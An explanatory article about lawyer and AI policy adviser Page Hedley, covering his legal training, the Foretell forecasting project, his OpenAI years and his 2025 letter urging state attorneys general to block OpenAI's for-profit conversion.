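# Page Hedley: career in law and AI policy, and opposition to OpenAI's for-profit conversion

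## Legal training and posts outside OpenAI

Page Hedley is a lawyer and AI policy specialist who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018. Hedley became more widely known in April 2025 through an open letter that urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure*, a news report from the day the letter became public, names Hedley, Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI, and Tyler Whitmer of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology as the letter's main authors.

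OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm, controlled by the nonprofit, to raise money from investors. In December 2024 it proposed to turn that arm into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. Delaware's attorney general could contest the plan because OpenAI is a Delaware corporation, and California's could because the charity holds its assets there. Hedley was one of many opponents. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Restructure Paves Way for IPO and AI Spending Spree* (2025) describes a lawsuit by the co-founder Elon Musk and appeals to regulators from former employees and nonprofit leaders. A revised version of the conversion took effect in October 2025, and OpenAI now consists of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a company it oversees, OpenAI Group PBC.

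### Terms used in the dispute

By OpenAI's definition, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that works largely on its own and does better than people at most of the work that has economic value. A charitable purpose is the aim that a nonprofit must by law serve. OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, which is not the same as building AGI. Not for Private Gain (2025), the April letter, makes this distinction near the top of its first page. A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act in someone else's interest, and the directors of a nonprofit owe theirs to the public. Members of the public can seldom sue to enforce that duty themselves. Attorneys general, the chief legal officers of their states, are responsible for enforcing it.

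From 2019 to 2025 OpenAI had a capped-profit structure, in which the nonprofit controlled a company that limited investors' returns, to 100 times their investment for the earliest investors. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. In the podcast *Page Hedley and Gad Weiss on OpenAI’s Latest Corporate Governance Pivot* (2025), by Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues, Hedley explained that an attorney general can sue a nonprofit that neglects its purpose, whereas only shareholders can sue a PBC over how it balances the two. "The restructuring" means OpenAI's move from the capped-profit structure to a PBC.

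The OpenAI Charter is a 2018 statement of the principles OpenAI says it follows in carrying out its mission. In its stop-and-assist commitment, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. Not for Private Gain is the name of both the April 2025 letter and later statements on the same website. The latest, Not for Private Gain (2026), is largely about the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of OpenAI's nonprofit board, which can require safety measures and halt a model's release.

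### The names in the records

Most records of Hedley's career before 2023 use the name Michael Page, so attributing them to Hedley is an inference. CSET's *Michael Page*, a staff biography from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a former policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI with a law degree from Cornell. Another CSET page lists Michael Page as the leader of a forecasting project called Foretell. An Associated Press story in Newsday gives Hedley the same OpenAI title. The Org's *Page Hedley*, an entry in an online staff directory, lists the Cornell degree, a CSET fellowship and Foretell.

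None of these sources states that the two names belong to one person, so the identification rests on matching career details. The match is good, but part of it depends on The Org, the only source that lists Cornell and Foretell beside Hedley's present name. The Org is a directory, and its entries are weaker evidence than an employer's own page. The OpenAI title matches without it, as does a later post at the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute listed the earlier name in its founding team, and Lawfare's *Page Hedley* lists Hedley as a senior adviser at the same small institute.

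### Law

The Org is also the only source for Hedley's first degree, a bachelor's in liberal arts from Amherst College in Massachusetts. CSET is a better source for Hedley's legal career. According to its biography, Hedley earned a JD, the standard American law degree, *magna cum laude* (with high honours) from Cornell Law School and was editor-in-chief of the *Cornell Law Review*. Students run most American law reviews, choosing which professors' articles to publish, checking every footnote and editing the text. The editor-in-chief is responsible for the result.

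Hedley then clerked for Guido Calabresi, a judge on the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which hears appeals from the federal trial courts of New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Calabresi is a former dean of Yale Law School and a founder of the economic analysis of law. Such clerkships are hard to get and usually last a year. Clerks read briefs, research the law and help draft opinions.

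The biography lists two litigation jobs. Hedley was an associate, a salaried lawyer below the rank of partner, at Williams & Connolly, a Washington law firm known for trial work, mostly on behalf of companies and prominent individuals. Hedley was also a staff attorney at Public Citizen Litigation Group, the litigation arm of the consumer-advocacy nonprofit Public Citizen. The group handles cases on matters such as consumer protection, open government and access to the courts, often against companies or federal agencies. Hedley also taught part-time as an adjunct professor at American University Washington College of Law.

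CSET's biography gives no dates, case names or course titles for any of this. It places the legal jobs before Hedley's turn to artificial intelligence and lists no post between them and OpenAI. It shows that Hedley was a highly credentialed litigator who had worked on the public-interest side, but not whether Hedley had handled charity law, the field central to the 2025 dispute.

### Foretell

After OpenAI, Hedley joined CSET as a research fellow and led Foretell, a crowd-forecasting platform that opened to the public in June 2020. Volunteers gave probabilities for future events, and the site combined their answers into one forecast. In *Introducing Foretell* (2020), CSET set the project the very broad question of what the "technology-security landscape" would look like in 2025.

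A question such as "Will relations between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley improve?" is hard to score because people will still disagree about the answer after the fact. Foretell's method addressed this problem. A forecast is only testable if it concerns a definite event by a definite date. One common test is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it occurs and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and the average over many questions distinguishes accurate forecasters from those who are only confident.

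Hedley and two CSET colleagues, Catherine Aiken and Dewey Murdick, proposed one way around this in an October 2020 brief, *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020). They started from the large question and wrote three scenarios for the following five years. Axios previewed these as different combinations of the AI industry's fortunes and technology tensions between the United States and China (*How crowd forecasting can predict the future*, 2020). They then linked the scenarios to near-term trends that the crowd could forecast. If the forecasts move as expected under one scenario, that scenario becomes more credible years before anyone can observe the outcome.

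The most fully worked example was what Foretell called an issue campaign, which Hedley and Aiken opened in August 2021, on the future of the relationship between the US Department of Defense and Silicon Valley. CSET had already surveyed American AI professionals in 2020 about their attitudes to defence-funded work. The campaign broke the subject into measurable components for the crowd to forecast. CSET then compared the crowd's forecasts with the views of a group of experts who disagreed with one another. Page (2022) wrote in *Just Released CSET Paper* that the crowd served to "reduce uncertainty and arbitrate disagreement" among the experts.

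In a hypothetical case, one expert expects relations to warm and another expects them to cool, and both watch the value of defence contracts that go to large technology firms. If the first expects that value to rise and the second expects it to fall, a well-calibrated crowd's forecast is evidence about who is closer. But if both expect a rise and disagree about whether contracts are a good indicator of the relationship, no forecast of their value will settle the disagreement. Splitting the question into parts is still useful because it shows the experts which kind of disagreement they have.

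In March 2021 Hedley published an analysis of the crowd's forecasts on the first 16 resolved questions that concerned trends with a historical record. It found that the crowd had outperformed projections that simply extended the past trends. The useful test is whether the crowd anticipated departures from those projections, since anyone can extend a trend. CSET cautiously presented the result as an early sign that crowds might be good at spotting breaks in a trend. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because the sample was small and all the questions resolved within about nine months of the project's launch, during a pandemic that disrupted many trends at once. Hedley, who led the project, also did the analysis.

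The Org credits Hedley with founding and managing Foretell. CSET's pages call Hedley "project lead" but not founder, and Foretell's publications show a shared effort, with Aiken, Murdick and the semiconductor specialist Saif M. Khan as co-authors on different pieces. In January 2022 Foretell became part of INFER, a larger programme meant to supply forecasts for US government policy decisions. The University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security ran INFER with Cultivate Labs, whose software Foretell had used. INFER's *A look back at 2022 and where we’re headed* (2022) credits a grant from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. The platform continued after Hedley's fellowship and has since become the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

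### Forecasting research and philanthropy

Open Philanthropy also supported Hedley directly with $52,500, according to an undated grant page. The grant was for several short projects while Hedley, who had recently left CSET, considered what to do next. Open Philanthropy cited Hedley's expertise in forecasting and AI policy and listed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI.

Hedley's next post, at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), combined the two subjects. FRI announced itself in December 2022 with a core team of six that included Hedley and, as chief scientist, Philip Tetlock, the University of Pennsylvania psychologist best known for research on why some people forecast much better than others. FRI wanted to work on questions that ordinary forecasting handles badly, such as very unlikely events and outcomes too distant for anyone to check. It started with one large data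 set, from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which more than 200 subject experts and skilled forecasters had debated threats to humanity over the next century and estimated their probabilities.

FRI faced a harder version of Foretell's problem, since a forecaster who puts a 3% chance on an AI catastrophe by 2100 will not live to see that forecast scored. One of FRI's planned answers was the conditional tree, in which experts estimate the probability of the distant outcome twice, once assuming some nearer event happens and once assuming it does not. If an expert says 10% in the first case and 2% in the second, the nearer event is worth watching, and the crowd can forecast it in the ordinary way. If both answers are 3%, the event has no bearing on the expert's forecast, however dramatic it may look. Another plan was reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters on unresolvable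 questions for predicting what another group of careful forecasters will say. FRI also proposed "epistemic audits" to help organisations find the disagreements that bear on their decisions, an idea similar to the Pentagon campaign. The announcement gives no titles or division of labour for most of the team, so it is not evidence that Hedley led any particular project.

Only The Org gives Hedley the title of chief executive, listing Hedley as "Chief Executive Officer and Senior Advisor" at FRI from December 2022 to July 2023. The end date cannot be right for both roles, because Frazier and colleagues introduced Hedley, in the present tense, as a senior adviser at FRI on the Lawfare podcast in May 2025. The executive post probably ended in July 2023 and the advisory one continued, but no FRI document confirms this. The Org also lists Hedley as a visiting scholar at the University of Pennsylvania,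 without a department or dates, and no university page supports the entry.

Hedley's last known employer before the letter was Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors on where to give. The Org, a directory, lists Hedley as Longview's "AI Programme Director" from April 2024 to April 2025. Obsolete also reported in April 2025 that Hedley had recently left an AI policy role there; its reporter disclosed having done media consulting for Longview in 2022. The directory is the only source for the exact title and for any indication of what the job involved. The duties matter because a programme director at a donor-advising organisation may direct a good deal of money to particular AI policy groups.

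Longview consists of two legal entities, one English and one American. Longview Philanthropy's *Organizational Structure* lists Tyler Whitmer, Hedley's co-author on Not for Private Gain, as a director of the American one. The page does not date Whitmer's appointment, so it does not prove that the two worked together there. Hedley signed the letter to the attorneys general as "OpenAI 2017-2018", without mentioning Longview or FRI.

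## The OpenAI years, 2017 to 2018

### The adviser's job

Hedley joined OpenAI in 2017, when it was still purely a nonprofit laboratory, and left in 2018. The Associated Press reported in *Ex-OpenAI workers ask California and Delaware AGs to block for-profit conversion* (2025) that during those years OpenAI was still working out how best to steward the technology it wanted to build. The New Yorker reported in a 2026 investigation of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that Hedley was hired by Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI and later a co-founder of its competitor Anthropic.

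Very little is public about Hedley's daily work as a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI. The best evidence is a report that lists his earlier name among its authors, a press account of a presentation to executives, and his own recollections, given years later when he opposed the company's plans.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues), published in February 2018, surveyed how attackers might use AI systems that already existed or were plausible within five years. The report lists its 26 authors in order of contribution, and Michael Page of OpenAI is 23rd. If Page and Hedley are the same person, as the career details suggest, his part was probably small. Jack Clark, also of OpenAI, is third, and Amodei is last.

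The report grew out of a workshop at Oxford in February 2017 and dealt with deliberate harm. One of its examples is spear phishing, in which a fraudster uses personal details to deceive a particular victim. Convincing messages take research, so attackers have had to choose between sending a few good ones and many bad ones. Software that does the research and writing lets them send many good ones. Brundage and colleagues urged policymakers to work closely with technical researchers, and researchers to let the risk of misuse influence what they work on. They also wanted laboratories to consider restricting access to some systems and assessing risks before publishing.

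They called a "race to the bottom" on safety between groups competing to build AI a real and urgent danger, but beyond their scope. Hedley's best-documented work at OpenAI was about a similar danger.

### The "countries plan"

According to The New Yorker, Hedley gave OpenAI's executives an early presentation on how to avert a catastrophic AI arms race. He suggested that OpenAI might build a coalition of AI labs, which would eventually coordinate with an international body similar to NATO. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder and now its president, did not see how this would help the company beat its competitors. As Hedley remembered it, Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

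Brockman's counterproposal became known inside OpenAI as the "countries plan". According to Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*, OpenAI would get rival governments, including China's and Russia's, to compete for its technology, possibly by outbidding each other. Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, called the idea a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party's best choice leaves all of them worse off.

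In a made-up example of how that would work, two countries each decide whether to pay OpenAI. Paying costs 2, being the only country with the technology is worth 5, and being the only one without it means losing 10. If neither pays, both stay at 0. If one pays alone, it gains 3 and the other loses 10. If both pay, neither has an advantage and each loses 2. Paying is the better choice whatever the other country does, so both pay and end up worse off than if neither had, while only OpenAI gains.

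The New Yorker reported that executives discussed the approach with at least one potential donor and dropped it after several employees talked about quitting. Hedley told the magazine that Altman always gave more weight to the prospect of losing staff than to the possibility of the plan causing a war between great powers.

OpenAI disputes this account and calls it "ridiculous", according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*. But the evidence that executives discussed some such plan is fairly strong, because The New Yorker relied on several interviews and on documents from the time, and Clark described the plan's logic in his own words. The claims about what Brockman and Altman were thinking are weaker, because they depend mostly on Hedley's memory of conversations almost a decade old. Neither witness is neutral, since Clark had become a co-founder of Anthropic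 and Hedley had spent a year campaigning against OpenAI's restructuring.

### The Charter

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, during the years Hedley lists for his employment there. In an interview that December, Altman said that "we" had talked, while writing it, about what OpenAI would refuse to do for any amount of money, but he did not say who took part. Hedley has often cited the Charter, but he did not claim in the letter to the attorneys general or on the Lawfare podcast that he had helped write it. As a policy and ethics adviser, he may well have contributed, but this is a guess.

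OpenAI's stop-and-assist commitment addressed the race that Brundage and colleagues had set aside. Two laboratories close to AGI may both skip safety tests they would prefer to run if each believes that pausing would let the other finish first. If the one behind drops out and lends its staff and computers to the leader, the leader can slow down without being overtaken.

The promise applies only if the other project is "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" and comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The Charter leaves the specifics to case-by-case agreements, but gives as a typical trigger a better-than-even chance of success within the next two years. These terms give OpenAI wide discretion, since it can decide that a competitor does not share its values or has only a 40% chance of success. The promise also works best in a race between two laboratories. If five are close and one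 withdraws, the leader still has three rivals.

Even so, the commitment makes sense only if OpenAI can succeed without building AGI itself. Hedley made this point on the podcast with Frazier and colleagues after the other guest, Gad Weiss, a fellow in law and business at New York University, said that the first part of OpenAI's mission was to build AGI. Hedley replied that building it was only one way to carry out the mission, and that OpenAI would consider its mission accomplished if someone else built it.

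The wording of the Charter mostly supports Hedley. OpenAI says there that it will try to build AGI directly but will also consider its mission fulfilled "if our work aids others to achieve this outcome". This is slightly narrower than Hedley's version, since OpenAI's work has to contribute. Not for Private Gain, which Hedley signed, quotes a 2019 interview in which Brockman took the same view, saying that the goal was for AGI to go well for the world, not for OpenAI to build it. Weiss's reading also has some basis, because OpenAI says in the Charter that it must be at the cutting edge of AI to be effective and that advocacy alone would not be enough. A strong competitive position therefore matters as a means to the mission.

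### How the 2019 structure worked

OpenAI raised $130.5 million as a nonprofit, but by March 2019 it expected to need billions for computing and staff to stay at the cutting edge, more than donors would give. Hedley, who does not treat the expense as a pretext for restructuring, told Frazier and colleagues that the founders could not easily have foreseen it. He called the resulting structure a "grand compromise" that was reasonable on paper.

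"I was there when they were converting from the nonprofit," Hedley said. In his account, staff had discussed what OpenAI's incentives would be if it came close to AGI. They expected the money and power at stake to tempt investors, and even employees with equity, and they planned safeguards against this. Hedley compared these safeguards to Odysseus being tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

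OpenAI announced the structure on 11 March 2019, after the period Hedley gives for his employment. He did not explain the gap on the podcast, and the hosts did not ask about it. His recollection is therefore better evidence for the earlier discussions than for the final terms. A comment by OpenAI's Brockman on the day of the announcement supports Hedley's account of the purpose of the safeguards. Asked on the forum Hacker News why OpenAI had not simply become a public benefit corporation, Brockman answered that it needed to write its own rules, and listed a fiduciary duty to the Charter, capped returns and full control by the nonprofit.

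OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money. It was originally a limited partnership called OpenAI LP and later became a limited liability company (LLC). An LLC can have a manager who runs the business while the investors hold only a financial interest. OpenAI made the nonprofit the manager, with complete authority over the company's operations.

The company's operating agreement, the contract that sets out how an LLC works, put the mission and the Charter ahead of profit. Investors and employees had to sign documents accepting this, even if they lost some or all of their stake as a result. Hedley pointed out that the agreement would not have been enough by itself, because the attorneys general could not have enforced it. But they could enforce the duties of the charity that managed the company. If the company had rushed out a dangerous model to please investors, an attorney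 general could have sued the nonprofit's directors for allowing it.

OpenAI also allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's directors to hold a financial stake in the company at any one time. Directors with a stake could not vote on matters where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payments to investors.

OpenAI also capped investors' returns. The earliest investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, so a $10 million stake could return up to $1 billion. If the stake would otherwise have earned $5 billion, the other $4 billion would go to the nonprofit. The investor would keep all of a return below the cap, such as $600 million.

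A cap that high only matters if the company becomes one of the most valuable in history, which is the case OpenAI had in mind. In 2019 it said that if it succeeded, it expected to create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe investors and employees. The cap was also meant to change behaviour. Altman said in 2021 that OpenAI had been very nervous about the incentive unlimited profit creates. Once the $10 million stake has reached $1 billion, its owner gains nothing if the company takes more risk to raise it to $5 billion.

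Some people doubt that capping returns at 100 times the investment limits anything. Hedley replied that investors had become unhappy with the cap, and they would hardly object to a limit they never expected to reach. This is a fair point, but how far it supports the figure of 100 depends on which investors were unhappy. OpenAI had said it expected to set lower caps for later investors, and someone capped at 10 or 20 times could object without believing that a return of 100 times was likely.

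The last safeguard reserved AGI for the nonprofit. Microsoft, which first invested in July 2019, received rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, but not to AGI. Hedley suggested that the nonprofit could hand AGI to the US government or to a group of other nonprofits. Altman included this safeguard in the list he gave senators in May 2023, saying that OpenAI had reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern. It was potentially the most valuable of the protections, but also the hardest to apply, because someone would have to decide when a system counted as AGI, and OpenAI's test of "most economically valuable work" is open to dispute.

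Weiss doubted that formal rules of this kind could settle who controlled OpenAI. He argued that because the company depended on Altman and on its investors' money, Altman and the investors would have power over it however the documents allocated authority. He had a strong example in November 2023, when the nonprofit's board used its legal authority to dismiss Altman but took him back after employees and outside partners revolted.

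This is a serious objection to relying on the board, but a weaker one to relying on the attorneys general, whose power to enforce the mission was the part of the structure Hedley considered most important. OpenAI's employees could threaten to leave and its investors could withhold money, but neither threat puts as much pressure on a state official as on the board. When the attorneys general acted in 2025, they allowed OpenAI to replace the structure in return for 20 concessions, which the latest Not for Private Gain statement traces to agreements with the two states.

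## The 2025 letter and Hedley's case against conversion

In April 2025, the month he left Longview, Hedley and his co-authors wrote to the attorneys general to oppose OpenAI's for-profit conversion. They sent the letter on 17 April, as they noted in a May follow-up, Not For Private Gain (2025), and made it public on 23 April. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, reported that they also shared it with the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit.

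Hedley is the letter's first listed signatory, followed by Sunny Gandhi, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, and Tyler Whitmer. Gandhi and Whitmer were the other two main authors. There is no public account of who wrote which part, so the letter's arguments are best attributed to the group. Hedley's interviews are better evidence of how he would make the case himself.

He told the Associated Press that he personally opposed the plan because he was worried about "who owns and controls this technology once it's created". He said he had watched with concern as OpenAI cut corners on safety testing and rushed out products to beat its competitors. He expected the new structure to increase the incentive to rush and leave nobody with the authority to object.

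A month later, Frazier and colleagues asked what the signatories had wanted from the letter. Hedley said they wrote it mainly for the two attorneys general, and partly because so many people were treating the restructuring as a question of fair market value. Press coverage presented the nonprofit as giving up a stake in a company, for which it had to get a good price. Hedley thought fair market value was the wrong question. He did not connect the campaign with his departure from Longview in either interview.

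### The signatories and their requests

More than 30 people signed the letter. Ten of them, including Hedley, had worked at OpenAI, though Goldman counted nine and left him out. Hedley was the only one of the ten who had left before OpenAI set up its capped-profit company. He told Frazier and colleagues that he could only speculate about the reasons for the new plan.

Three signatories were Nobel laureates: the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz. Hart won the prize for work on contract theory, which deals partly with who should have control in situations a contract does not cover. Law professors from Harvard, Columbia, UCLA and other universities also signed. They brought academic authority to a case about corporate and charity law, though their signatures are evidence only that they agreed with the letter, not that they helped write it.

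Not for Private Gain made two main requests. The first was that the attorneys general demand OpenAI's answers to 13 questions it listed. One was what had changed between May 2023, when Altman told Congress that OpenAI's structure kept it focused on its mission, and September 2024. Others were whether the board had approved a funding round that depended on the restructuring, and who would have any recourse if the new company did something plainly harmful to humanity.

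The second request was to stop the restructuring and keep the 2019 safeguards. Since those safeguards had not stopped OpenAI's management from trying to remove them, the signatories also wanted a stronger nonprofit board. Most directors would have no financial interest in the company, and the board would have its own staff and budget. The attorneys general would remove any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision to restructure.

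OpenAI replied that any changes would be made so the broader public could benefit from AI, and that the nonprofit would grow as the company grew. It compared its planned PBC to Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work". The group answered that none of the former OpenAI staff who signed the letter worked at Anthropic. OpenAI's statement did not explain why the nonprofit had to give up control.

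### Other challenges to the plan

Musk, who owned the competitor xAI, was already suing OpenAI in federal court, accusing it and Altman of betraying its founding principles. According to Obsolete, the California attorney general's office had just refused to let Musk sue in the state's name, noting that he appeared to have a personal and financial interest in OpenAI's assets. Hedley's group avoided this problem by asking the attorneys general to act on their own authority. Hedley told the Associated Press that some signatories supported Musk's lawsuit and that others were "understandably cynical" about it.

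Less than two weeks before the letter became public, twelve former OpenAI employees asked the judge in Musk's case for permission to file a brief. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who also signed the letter, filed the request for them. Goldman names five former employees who took part in both efforts, and Hedley is not one of them.

A coalition of California nonprofits, foundations and labour groups had petitioned the state's attorney general on 9 April. Press reports said the coalition was mainly concerned with the price the nonprofit would receive, a focus Hedley rejected. But in the *Petition to Attorney General re OpenAI* (2025), the coalition also asked the state to halt the restructuring, account for the full value of the charity's assets and transfer them to one or more independent nonprofits. Hedley's group instead wanted OpenAI's own nonprofit to keep control of the company,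 under a better board.

### A fair price for control

The letter's argument starts from *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), in which a Delaware court held that the people who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose. An act that clearly threatens the purpose is *ultra vires*, or beyond the corporation's legal powers. OpenAI's directors therefore had to show that the restructuring would help ensure that AGI benefits humanity, not just that it would do some other kind of good.

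Hedley put the same test to Frazier and colleagues and accepted that some conversions pass it. He cited nonprofit hospitals that became companies as the relevant precedent. He also imagined a nonprofit that aims to make excellent smartphones at low prices, where the founders chose the wrong legal form and converting would serve their purpose.

Hedley argued that a conversion can fail to advance a nonprofit's mission even if the price is fair. For example, a nonprofit that exists to protect a particular patch of rainforest does not advance its mission by selling it to a lumber company at market value. In the letter, the signatories compared OpenAI's conversion to a nonprofit devoted to the safe development of nuclear technology selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other charitable work. This analogy is closer because a lumber company will certainly cut down the trees,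 whereas OpenAI's investors might or might not push it into doing harm, though the nonprofit would certainly lose the power to stop them.

OpenAI made this argument easier by saying that, under the plan, its nonprofit would pursue charitable initiatives "in sectors such as health care, education, and science". These are good causes, but not the one OpenAI was founded to serve. The signatories cited *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger*, a 1977 California case about a nonprofit that wanted to lease out its hospital and spend the rent on clinics. The court held that the hospital's owner had to keep running a hospital, even if the new use was desirable.

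The signatories also doubted that the nonprofit would be paid anything for giving up control. OpenAI planned to exchange the nonprofit's existing financial interest for shares in the PBC. If that interest were worth a hypothetical $30 billion and the nonprofit received $30 billion in shares, it would have given up control for nothing.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor and one of the podcast's hosts, asked Hedley why the nonprofit couldn't accept a fair price and pursue its mission without the distraction of running a company. He suggested that if OpenAI might build AGI, a fair price would be enormous, perhaps a trillion dollars.

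Hedley replied that this was not what the donors had paid for. Someone who wanted to turn AI profits into charity in 2015, he said, could have invested in OpenAI and Google and given away the returns. He also said that money is no substitute for control of the company. If investors want a model released next week, but the tests for whether it could help someone make a bioweapon need two more months, a board with a legal duty to the public can delay the release.

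These answers work well against the plan OpenAI had announced, but less well against Rozenshtein's hypothetical. The donors' intent matters legally, but it does not show that a trillion dollars would do less for the mission than control of one company. Control of OpenAI also doesn't let the board delay Google's models. Obsolete's reporter, who was sympathetic to the letter, suggested that a sale might pass the test if it left a truly independent nonprofit with $150 billion that would lobby for binding national and international safeguards on all AI developers. The signatories wrote that money could no longer buy as much influence over AGI as the nonprofit already had, but they gave little evidence for this, so it remains unclear whether any price would be enough.

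### Who could enforce the mission

In the structure OpenAI proposed in December 2024, the PBC's directors would make decisions about its technology. In Hedley's example of the unfinished tests, they could choose to wait two months or decide that the money mattered more. Only shareholders could sue them over that choice, and Hedley pointed out that shareholders are unlikely to complain that a company has favoured them too much.

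He added that nobody had ever held a PBC to account for how it balanced the two. Whitmer was more precise in 80,000 Hours' *Don't believe OpenAI's "nonprofit" spin (emergency pod with Tyler Whitmer)*, a podcast recorded in May 2025, saying that there was no reported case of a shareholder successfully suing to enforce a PBC's mission in the more than ten years since Delaware created the form. The public would therefore be swapping a duty with an official enforcer for one that no court was known to have enforced. The lack of cases does not prove that such a lawsuit would fail, because few people may have had a reason to bring one.

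Weiss, the other guest on the Lawfare podcast, objected that the default rules for PBCs "don't matter much" because investors and founders of private start-ups routinely write their own arrangements. Shareholders could therefore get much more control over safety decisions than the default rules give them. By then OpenAI had announced a revised plan in which the nonprofit would keep some form of control.

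Hedley had already accepted that OpenAI could give the mission priority in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document. But he said that OpenAI had not promised to do so, and that he would assume it wouldn't until it did. He and Weiss therefore mostly agreed about the law but disagreed about what to expect from OpenAI. The final agreement did put the mission first, though only for safety and security decisions, and according to Not For Private Gain (2026), the attorneys general had to secure this as a concession. A PBC could be made to protect the mission, as Weiss said, but Hedley had good reason not to count on OpenAI to do it unprompted.

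Hedley did not directly answer Weiss's broader objection that Altman and the investors would have power over OpenAI whatever its documents said. The letter itself contains evidence for that objection, because the conduct it criticizes happened while the nonprofit was legally in charge. To show that OpenAI was not obviously the safest company to build AGI, the signatories listed reports that it had rushed safety tests to meet a release date and broken a promise to give 20% of its computing power to a safety team.

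The signatories addressed this difficulty in a footnote, writing that if OpenAI oversteps an enforceable commitment, the answer is to enforce the commitment, not to remove it. This is a good reason for the attorneys general to act, but it does not show that the nonprofit's directors would have stood up to Altman without them. Whitmer later conceded a good deal to the sceptics. In November 2025, when the host of 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* read out a listener's comment that the nonprofit's control had been "illusory in practice", Whitmer called this "not a crazy reaction".

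There is now some evidence that formal powers can matter. Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, testified in Musk's case that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models and had met no resistance. It is hard to say whether this seriously tested the committee's power without knowing how long the delays were or what OpenAI gave up by delaying.

### Where interests diverge

Hedley gave a more cynical answer to Rozenshtein's question about the trillion dollars, asking why investors would want the restructuring if the nonprofit expected to be richer after it. He described the interests of investors and the public as "some sort of zero sum game", in which one side gains wealth or avoids limits on risk by leaving the other worse off.

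Weiss disagreed with both points. He said that attention to safety is often good business, and that a structure that brought in capital and talent on better terms could make OpenAI a stronger competitor, which might benefit everyone.

Weiss has the stronger argument on wealth. Suppose the company would be worth 100 under the profit caps, with 40 going to investors and 60 to the nonprofit. If the restructuring leaves the total at 100 and gives investors 70, the nonprofit loses the 30 they gain. But if ordinary shares attract enough money to raise the total to 200, a 35% stake gives the nonprofit 70 and leaves investors 130. Both gain in the second case, so investors' support for the restructuring does not show whether the nonprofit would gain or lose. OpenAI had not published figures that would settle the question.

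Hedley said the old structure let OpenAI raise money and sell products, and stopped it from serving investors only when doing so was clearly against the public interest. The dispute, he argued, was only about those cases, in which either investors or the public would gain at the other's expense.

This clears up a misunderstanding, since Hedley never meant that investors and the public disagree about everything. It also makes the claim true almost by definition, so the question becomes how often and how badly the two conflict. Weiss thought there were good reasons to believe that investors did not intend to abandon the mission. Hedley replied that they would have no responsibility for it. That reply is strong because a company can drift from its mission without anyone intending it to. A series of decisions like the one about the two months of testing is enough, if the people making them have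 no duty to decide in the public's favour.

### Capital and talent

Weiss's practical argument for conversion was that building AGI takes a great deal of money and very good staff. Most start-ups fail, so investors need the few that succeed to pay extremely well. Skilled researchers can work for large technology companies or other start-ups, so an employer has to offer shares that might become very valuable. It is difficult or impossible for a nonprofit to offer such returns or shares. In Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI had made a similar argument about its capped-profit structure, saying that all its significant competitors could offer conventional equity.

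The signatories replied that OpenAI had deliberately accepted a competitive disadvantage. They argued that helping OpenAI win serves its mission only if humanity is better off with OpenAI in the lead, and that its most important difference from its competitors was the duty to the public that it now wanted to give up. They expected OpenAI to say that an American company must beat China, and answered that OpenAI could offer its staff and computers to another American company or to the government.

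They also asked why OpenAI needed to remove the nonprofit's control. According to OpenAI, investors had complained about its unfamiliar capital structure, chiefly the profit caps. OpenAI had not explained why changing the caps would require changing who controlled the company. One signatory, the University of Chicago economist Luigi Zingales, doubted that even the caps were a problem, saying in a separate statement that a limit of 100 times the investment "does not really constrain its ability to raise funds".

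OpenAI's fundraising can support either side. Obsolete reported that OpenAI had raised more than $46 billion since October 2024, which suggests that investors were not staying away. But OpenAI had reportedly given them the right to ask for most of the money back if it did not restructure in time. Their willingness to buy shares in a company that was about to drop its old structure is not evidence that they would have paid as much for shares in one that planned to keep it.

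Hedley said little about this on the podcast, except that a mission-first company may still raise money. In the November episode, Whitmer said that OpenAI did not seem to have had much trouble finding investors or staff, but that nobody outside the company had the data to tell whether the structure had begun to hold it back. This is the objection to the letter that its authors did least to refute.

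### OpenAI among its competitors

Rozenshtein ended by asking why any of this still mattered. Google seemed to him to be in the best position, and there were strong competitors in the United States and China. If someone else was likely to build AGI first, OpenAI's legal form might be a side issue.

Hedley gave three reasons to care about the conversion. First, Altman had made commitments to the public and to Congress, and letting OpenAI drop them would set a bad precedent. Second, OpenAI was still one of a few companies with a real chance of building AGI first. Third, and most important to Hedley, OpenAI was meant to be a role model. He said that without regulation, companies were setting standards for one another. When one publishes its plan for testing models or promises a government agency early access, the others face criticism if they do not follow. OpenAI was supposed to lead this "race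 to the top", and it could do so even as one competitor among many.

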